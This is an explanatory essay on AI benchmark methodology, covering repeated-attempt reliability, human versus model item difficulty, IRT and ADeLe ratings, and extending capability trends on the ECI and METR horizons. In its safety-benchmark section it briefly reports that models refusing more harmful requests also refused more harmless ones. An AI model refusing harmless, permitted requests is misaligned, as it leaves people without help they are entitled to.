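A model with a 29% chance of solving each problem would have solved nearly all of them in 32 runs. GPT-5 gained less with each doubling of the number of runs, and Epoch estimated that the share of problems it solved would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

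Even 132 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. By the method used earlier for small tiers, the model could still have a 2% chance of solving it on each attempt. Epoch gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving that problem. The 2026 correction of FrontierMath also showed that some of the unsolved problems were faulty.

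The same runs give a rough measure of reliability. GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once but only about 85 in an average run, so its average success rate on those 134 was about 63%. Epoch suggests checking whether a new model's gains come from problems that earlier models had sometimes solved, which would mean it has become more reliable, or from problems that no model had solved, which would mean it has gained a new ability.

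### Every Tier 4 problem solved at least once

Epoch also counts the problems that any model has solved on any run, which it jokingly calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink". For FrontierMath's research-level Tier 4, this count rose in 2026 from 13 problems to all of them.

| Tier 4 | Best single run | Ever solved by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2026 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| After GPT-5.2 Pro's run | 15 of 48 (31%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
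| March 2026 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| September 2026 (corrected version) | 40 of 41 (98%) | All |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains the second row. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that models had solved before, and four that no model had solved. The last row has fewer problems because of the June correction.

GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 in September, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a story from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

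OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Astra did not solve the whole tier in one run. The perfect record combines results from different models, dates and test set-ups. It shows that at least one system could solve each problem, but not how often any system would.

The gap between the combined count and a single run varies. In its one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 17 problems that any model had ever solved. On Tiers 1 to 3 in October 2025, the best single run solved 29% of the problems, about half of the 57% that models had solved at least once. A typical run scores lower, since the best run was selected for its high score.

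A model can solve a problem in only one of many attempts. In March, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4, and in one of those runs it became the first model to solve a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. His paper *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* analyses 11 runs of an unnamed model, probably GPT-5.4. Only one run gave the correct answer, and the other ten averaged 2.2 points out of 7 for the steps of the solution.

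One success in 11 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 38%. The correct answer was presented as "our best guess", and the other ten were hedged too. A user without the answer key could not have picked out the correct run from the model's stated confidence.

### Humanity's First Exam

People expect a model to solve simple tasks every time, and an automated process may depend on that reliability. If a process makes 50 independent requests and each has a 97% chance of success, it finishes without an error about 22% of the time.

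*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, so the researchers could measure consistency across variants as well as across repeated attempts.

| | Five best models |
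|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 86% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

For weaker models, the difference between the last two measures reached 80 points. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how unreliable it can be on elementary tasks.

The consistency score combines two kinds of failure. A model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, or it may always fail one variant while solving the others. Retrying can help only with the first kind.

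The 86% is also not an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. An ordinary set of easy questions would probably produce fewer failures.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on questions with text and symbols. The overall figure therefore probably understates how consistent a model will be on text alone, and anyone who needs it to read pictures should look at the visual results separately.

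## Is what is hard for people also hard for models?

People find the questions in Humanity's First Exam easy, yet even the best models sometimes fail them. Such failures complicate reports that describe a model's progress by how hard people find the items it solved. Difficulty tiers and time horizons are usually based on difficulty for people, whereas item response theory (IRT) uses difficulty for models. Readers tend to assume that the two agree.

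### What readers infer from a single result

The assumption matters most when a report concerns a single item. Suppose a model's ability on the Rasch scale is either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and the model solves an item of difficulty 4. A model of ability 4 does this half the time and a model of ability 0 only 1.8% of the time, so the odds are now about 28 to 1 that the ability is 4. Solving an item of difficulty 0 would have raised the odds only to about 2 to 1. A failure is more informative on the easy item, where it would make the lower ability about 28 times as likely as the higher one.

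A reader is right to be impressed when a model solves even one item that is very hard for models, or put off when it fails one that is easy for models. But if an item is hard only for people, and both weaker and stronger models would nearly always solve it, a success is almost no evidence of whether the model is weak or strong.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of human difficulty.

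They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on ten questions each, and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants expected questions that are hard for people to be hard for ChatGPT too, though to a lesser degree. They then saw its result on one other question and revised their prediction of how it would do on a hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a hard question raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified for this model, because a question's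 difficulty for people did not predict the model's results.

Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every question, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

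Odd mistakes can also make people less willing to use a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some parents saw answers in which the chatbot had misread the question as a person might, and the others saw bizarre answers. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

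### How far a result spreads to other subjects

Seeing a model's answer to one question doesn't always change whether people expect it to answer another correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, with each participant judging 15 pairs of questions, which implies more than a thousand participants.

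For most random pairs, people did not change their minds. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, should not affect what they expect in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict when beliefs would change. For random pairs, its predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

A more capable model can be worse in use when people assume that a model that solves hard problems can also solve easier ones. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones, and will get more wrong answers than a user of the first model.

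Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They simulated users who rely on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right, and GPT-4 came last of eight models. But all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on their measure, and GPT-4 came first when the cutoff was 50%. The simulated users' beliefs also came from the trained predictor, not from people using the models.

The habit of treating AI as if it were a person may extend beyond judging difficulty to predicting a model's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their predictions were closer to people's own choices than to the model's.

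None of these experiments used news stories or benchmark scores, and the models are old. Still, the results suggest that a headline like "AI solves a famous open problem" will probably raise readers' expectations for easier work in the same field, including work the model often gets wrong. A headline like "AI fails a child's puzzle" will probably lower their expectations, even for harder work the model does well. Readers of either headline need to know how the model does on other items of the same kind.

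### How well human difficulty predicts models' results

Dreyfuss and Raux's flat line is an extreme case. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated each item from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to fail it. Models got fewer items right as this percentage rose, and the correlations were almost always high.

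The two results may differ because the items were hard for different reasons. The harder addition tasks had more digits to carry, and each extra step gives both people and models another chance to make an error. Adults may fail a school mathematics question because they have forgotten a formula, which is much less of a problem for a language model.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no difficulty level low enough for models to be generally reliable, even where human difficulty predicted success well. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions. A model that could add numbers of 50 or more digits might fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

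In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that later models still made simple errors, but not how often. Those models are now old too, and leading models make far fewer simple errors, but Humanity's First Exam shows that they still make some.

Human difficulty looks like a poorer guide to model difficulty in two results: the weak relation NIST found between GPQA-Diamond's labels and difficulty for models, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data. Part of the reason is that a correlation weakens when the items span a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose that human and model difficulty have a correlation of 0.8 across a collection that runs from primary school to research. In a part of the collection where human difficulty varies only a quarter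 as much, the correlation falls to about 0.3, even with the same underlying relation. GPQA's labels run only from hard undergraduate to expert level, so a weak correlation there is compatible with a strong one overall. Human difficulty can therefore be a good guide to whether a model is more likely to solve a school exercise or a research problem, even if it doesn't reliably predict which of two research problems the model will solve.

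### ADeLe: rating what an item demands

A single difficulty rating doesn't explain why an item is hard. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) gave each item 18 ratings instead. Their method, ADeLe, uses written rules to score how much of each ability or kind of knowledge an item demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

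GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other.

Unlike an IRT estimate, an ADeLe rating depends only on the item and the rules, so adding a new model can't change the estimated abilities of the old ones. Adding more hard items should not change them either. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of a set of natural science items correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the set contained 500 copies of every item at level 5, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

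The ratings can also explain results that look contradictory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compare four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning, using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5.

| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically 2 or less for all three kinds of reasoning |
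| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K, less than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4 for reasoning, sometimes 5 |

A reader could conclude that the model reasons well after seeing only the first score, or that it can't reason after seeing only the last.

One of ADeLe's 18 scales, "volume", rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the task. METR's time horizon uses that time as its only measure of difficulty. ADeLe scores volume separately from reasoning because a task can take longer without requiring deeper thought. A model that gets each of ten sums right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, although no sum is harder than the others.

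The work's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), tested how well the ratings predict success on individual items. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a predictor on the ratings and scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictors scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. On new tasks, they slightly beat a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, which scored 0.79.

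Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure seems to be the ranking score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks (0.88 in the preprint), not the share of the method's predictions that were correct.

The fall to 0.75 was largest for reasoning models such as o1, partly because, according to the preprint, too few items were hard enough to make them fail. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its items only reach a certain difficulty, and current models are far stronger than those tested.

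### One ability or several?

ADeLe's makers chose its 18 scales in advance, which the *ADELE technical blog* argues is better than discovering abilities afterwards from models' results. The number of scales is therefore not a finding about how many abilities models have. The preprint reports that six of the scales predict success nearly as well as all 18, but the published version reports that no tested subset did.

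Other researchers let the results determine the number of abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, uses a form of IRT in which a model can have several abilities and an item can depend on more than one. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was for. Two main dimensions emerged every time, and Ai2 identified them as general reasoning and safety.

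The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension, ignoring whether the correlation is positive or negative.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
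| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is one of Ai2's safety tests, but a model can fail its questions just by mixing up who did what. WMDP awards points for lacking knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so models that reason better get lower scores.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of unseen results, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions. Ai2 also warns that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

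*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which looks only at safety tests, shows how much the choice matters. It covers 192 models and eight benchmarks, but only 134 models had the complete results needed for this part of the analysis. One dimension explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of requests whose harm depends on context.

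Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two effects would partly cancel out in an average "safety score". The count of three dimensions is less certain, because another statistical criterion favoured two, and truthfulness and contextual harm each rest on only two benchmarks. The researchers also named the dimensions based on which benchmarks grouped together.

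### The case for one general ability

One ability explains much of how models perform on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All six of Ai2's reasoning benchmarks fell on a single dimension, even though they range from competition mathematics to following instructions.

Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 on MMLU between ability in STEM subjects and ability in the rest. This is stronger evidence than it might seem, because they grouped the questions beforehand by the subjects MMLU's designers had assigned, so the data could have shown two clearly separate abilities. Searching the data for groups of questions that behave alike, by contrast, always produces some set of dimensions.

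But a high correlation in a very mixed sample of models can hide differences between similar ones. A large model beats a tiny one at nearly everything, which makes a single number look sufficient. If we keep only models whose general ability varies a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.965 falls to about 0.68. Two leading models have similar overall ability, so their particular strengths matter more to someone choosing between them.

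*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compromises by estimating one general ability plus a separate one for each subject. Its results on MMLU suggest that the general ability alone may not be enough. Its method also produced more reliable rankings than competing methods on a public leaderboard. A short report using this approach would give the general estimate first and add a subject only where the model does clearly better or worse than that estimate predicts.

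### What would settle the matter

Existing datasets each contain some of the necessary evidence. METR has human times and model results, SWE-bench Verified has developers' estimates and model results, and ADeLe has detailed ratings and model results. A decisive test would record all of these for the same items:

1. Choose several hundred items from different subjects, ranging from a few seconds of human work to several days.
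2. Have several people attempt each item, and record their failures as well as their times.
3. Ask experts to rate the items before they see any model's results, and add ratings of the ADeLe kind.
4. Run many models on every item several times, and estimate difficulty from the results of the older ones.
5. Show each method a newer model's results on a tenth of the items, and have it predict the rest.

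If human time predicted the remaining results as well as the other measures did, readers could take time horizons and human-rated tiers largely at face value. If difficulty estimated from older models predicted them much better, human ratings would still help explain what an item involves, but evaluators should not use them to forecast success. Comparing predictions based on one ability score per model with predictions based on several would show whether the extra scores are worth reporting. That comparison should include newer models with similar overall scores, because a single score is least useful for telling them apart.

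Evaluators could test readers in the same way. They could give one group a headline score, another a table of tiers and a third a time horizon, then ask each group to predict the model's results on items they can see. The best format would be the one whose readers predict most accurately.

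## Can a trend be extended when the items change?

Forecasts of how the next models will score usually start from a line fitted to the scores of earlier models. The slope of that line depends on the benchmark's items as well as on the models.

Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 6, and the best model's ability on the Rasch scale rises by 2 every year. The table shows the best model's score each year, and the score it would get if the items were split equally among difficulties 0, 3 and 6.

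| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best model | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Score with items at 0 and 6 | 6% | 25% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 94% |
| Score with items at 0, 3 and 6 | 4% | 18% | 39% | 61% | 82% | 96% |

On the first benchmark, the score rises by about 20 points every year except between years 3 and 4, when it rises by 10. Progress seems to halve and then recover, although the growth in ability never slowed. By year 3 the models had solved most of the easy items but could not yet solve the hard ones, and the benchmark had no items of medium difficulty. On the second benchmark, the largest gain, 22 points, comes in that same year.

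A coverage gap can also hide a real change in the rate of progress. For the first score to rise by 20 points after year 3, ability would have to rise by 3.2 that year instead of 2. A reader would see steady progress even though ability had grown about 60% faster.

### Trends on scales that outlast a benchmark

An ability scale should remove this distortion because it accounts for item difficulty, and it can continue after a benchmark is saturated. This is the main argument for extending trends on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

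Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026 to draw two straight lines through the models that had set records on the index. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the record rose by 14 points a year from September 2024. Among other models it had risen by 6 points a year. The reasoning line also started nearly 5 points above the other one.

The reasoning line reaches 168.8 when extended to 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model. That interval is as wide as eight months of progress, even though the date is only six months after the last record in the data.

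A line through the record-setters also keeps rising during the pauses between records. No model in the data beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June, but the line rose to 165.2 by the start of September. Epoch AI checked for this problem in an earlier analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by repeating its calculations with the best score available on each day, and the main conclusions held.

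In that analysis, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves with similar six-month forecasts can differ greatly over five years, and one of the eight, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

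METR's original trend was a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the growth since 2023 changed along with the tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Growth in one year | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Growth in two years | 21-fold | 48-fold |

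Switching to the new suite more than doubles a two-year forecast, although 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The new tasks lowered the horizons of GPT-4-era models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but the results don't show which slope is correct.

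### Months behind and months ahead

Epoch AI has also built a version of its index for cybersecurity, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

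This lead became clear on newer, much harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both models had scored close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare them, and some early comparisons had also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known weakness in software into a working attack. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so it looked at real discoveries. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so the rise may reflect spending as much as ability. The seven-month lead applies to developing attacks and can't be extended to finding weaknesses.

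Estimating how many months ahead a model is requires a stronger assumption than estimating how many months behind it is. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as a model released eight months earlier. This finding depends only on the order of the models, so it would still hold if part of the scale were stretched. But when Epoch made its estimate, no other developer's model had reached Mythos Preview's score. Epoch had to extend the trend line beyond the earlier models to find when it would reach that score, which assumes that a point on the scale means the same amount of progress at the top as lower down. Once other developers' models reach that score, their release dates can be used to check the estimate without this assumption.

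### Where equal steps come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the results show only which models did better, and that the distances between models come from the curve the analyst chose to relate ability to success.

In the benchmark with items at 0 and 6, the estimated distance between the two groups depends heavily on that choice. One unit is the step from a 50% chance of success to a 73% chance. A model halfway between the groups solves about 95% of the easy items and 5% of the hard ones. Given those two percentages, the groups are 6 units apart on the Rasch curve and 5.4 on a curve based on the normal distribution. On a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, they are 15 units apart. If models took three years to cover that distance, progress would look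 ordinary on the first two scales and extremely fast on the third.

Items inside the gap could help to choose between the curves, because each curve predicts a different success rate there. In his note for METR, Barry fitted several curves, including a Cauchy one, to the results of Claude Opus 4.6. The reasonable alternatives changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about two and a half months of progress, so the choice of curve makes little difference to a trend over several years of METR's data.

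The objection applies more strongly to the ECI, which assumes that the curves for all its benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the fit would determine little more than the order of the models. Even that order can depend on which abilities the index covers. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't reproduce how people and these models rank on both benchmarks.

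Epoch concedes in its guide to the index that other things we care about, such as METR's time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

### Exponential in hours, linear in points

The same models can therefore show steady progress on Epoch's chart and exponential progress on METR's. Critics add that METR's horizon is nearly an exponential function of the plain percentage of tasks solved, doubling for about every 6 percentage points gained.

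The 6 points can be explained by the lengths of the tasks, which range from one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model whose horizon doubled would gain about 6 points. *How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy. It notes that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

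The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is a good reason not to treat hours as a measure of ability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that gain of about 7 hours would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The growth in hours is still an empirical finding. METR timed people separately from the models, and human time could have turned out to be unrelated to what models can do. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to results from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either. A fair summary of the results is "The length of software task that models can do has doubled every few months", whereas "AI has become twice as capable every few months" adds an assumption about what capability is, which no benchmark can test.

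### Did newer items produce the bend of 2024?

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress accelerated by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's horizon in October. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in the same period. Critics argue that if these separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress could look like an acceleration. METR's suite might have the same problem, since it combines very short tasks with much longer ones from a different collection.

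Switching to sharper items, on which success rises more steeply with ability, doesn't distort a trend if the fit accounts for the change. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit raises the log-odds of success by 1 on the old benchmarks and by 2 on the new ones. A fit that estimates both slopes correctly will show ability rising by one unit a year throughout. A fit that wrongly gives every benchmark a slope of 1.5 will show 0.67 units a year on the old benchmarks and 1.33 on the new ones, so the rate of progress will appear to double.

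The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope. The current method, which Epoch AI adopted in November 2026, pulls uncertain slopes towards a common value, so a little of the error could remain. Sharper items alone are still unlikely to explain the whole bend. To turn 6 points a year into 14, the new benchmarks would have to be more than twice as steep as the old ones, and the fit would have to give both the same slope.

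Epoch's own scores give the critics some support, though. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 10 points in less than 11 months. None of the three is a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. The faster gain might be due to new benchmarks or to the heavier use of reinforcement learning in training, which Epoch lists among the developments of that period. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier gain may also have been larger than 1.4 points.

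The evidence from METR's tasks is mixed. When Barry counted every short task as solved, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 became much steeper, as we would expect if short tasks separate models less sharply than long ones. If that were true, strong models should also have steeper curves than weak ones, but Barry got the best predictions by giving every model the same slope.

A different distortion would have made the bend look smaller. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models, so horizons should grow unusually fast as models cross that stretch. On the new suite, however, growth was faster after the stretch than during it. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days on average. It then doubled every 113 days through Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR's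 later correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the more recent doubling time only to about 130 days.

The fourth measure in Epoch's comparison, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Critics would predict this, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and its results don't depend on joining old tests to new ones. Epoch suggests the result may also reflect WeirdML's conditions, which recent training has not focused on. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably.

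Part of the 2024 change depends only on the order of the scores, not on how the scale is spaced. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. However, the intervals around these scores overlap.

Progress in mathematics and programming probably sped up, but by an uncertain amount. Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in these two fields, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training most. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether other fields kept pace, because Epoch rescales them to match its general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

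The size of the change also matters outside forecasting. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and the benchmark trend in that assessment used Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

### Forecasting easy and hard items separately

In 2022, several researchers described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from sudden gains in ability.

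Suppose an answer earns a mark only if all ten of its steps are correct. As the success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, whereas giving credit for each step would show the model's steady improvement.

Later work found that partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and scored models using the probabilities they gave to each answer. As small models grew, they first got better on easy questions and worse on hard ones, and then both trends reversed. The overall score barely moved while the trends offset each other, then rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

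Models can get worse on hard questions when they learn just enough to be misled. On a physics question about where heat *doesn't* flow, small models overlooked the negation and confidently chose the wrong answer. Wu and Lo used the separate trends for easy and hard questions to forecast when the overall score would start rising sharply. Their evidence comes from models of different sizes, so it does not show that successive leading models follow the same pattern.

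Separate forecasts also help with the benchmark at the start of this section. In year 3 the best model solves 88% of the easy items and 2% of the hard ones. A straight line through the overall scores predicts about 65% for year 4. Extending each group along its own Rasch curve predicts 98% on the easy items and 12% on the hard ones, which average to the correct 55%. However, the hard group's success rate is difficult to measure precisely. If the group has 100 items, 2% is only two successes, and one more or less would change the forecast noticeably.

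### What can be extended

Model rankings are the safest thing to extend. A new model that beats the current leader on a broad set of items will probably beat it on similar items that neither has seen. Forecasting a success rate is also reasonable when the new items come from the same source, the forecast covers only a few months, and current scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

Saturation makes even short forecasts much less precise. In a simplified calculation, *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 has an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one scoring 95% has an ECI of 176 ± 4. If ECI rises 14 points a year, those margins equal about 20 days and three and a half months of progress, respectively.

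A successful short forecast is weak evidence about the long-run trend. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5 and, three and a half months later, 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called an "on-trend improvement". But the newer model's interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Taken alone, that interval is consistent with no improvement or with a horizon that more than doubled. A direct comparison is more precise than the interval suggests because both models took the same tasks, but one such result can't distinguish a doubling every four months from one every seven.

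The date when a model will reach a distant score is much less certain, because it depends on how the scale is spaced and on items that nobody has written yet. Forecasts for other kinds of work are also unreliable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends for tasks such as driving and using a computer, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a month-long horizon in software would not imply one in law or medicine.

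To tell a real acceleration from a change of items, evaluators would need to run models from before and after 2024 on the same old and new items, then calculate the trend separately for each set. A real acceleration should appear at about the same date in both sets, as long as neither is saturated. If the items produced the bend, it should appear at the same level of ability, whenever a series of models reaches it. Epoch's two lines can't separate these explanations because they cover different levels of ability. The lower line ends at 135.6, and the reasoning line starts at 137.3. Running newer models with reasoning switched off could extend the lower line into the range where only reasoning models have scores.

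Evaluators would have to test older models on the new items before those models become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on its new suite, partly because some were no longer available. Evaluators would also need a method that can detect a gradual change in the rate of progress, since the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searches for a single date on which progress suddenly sped up.

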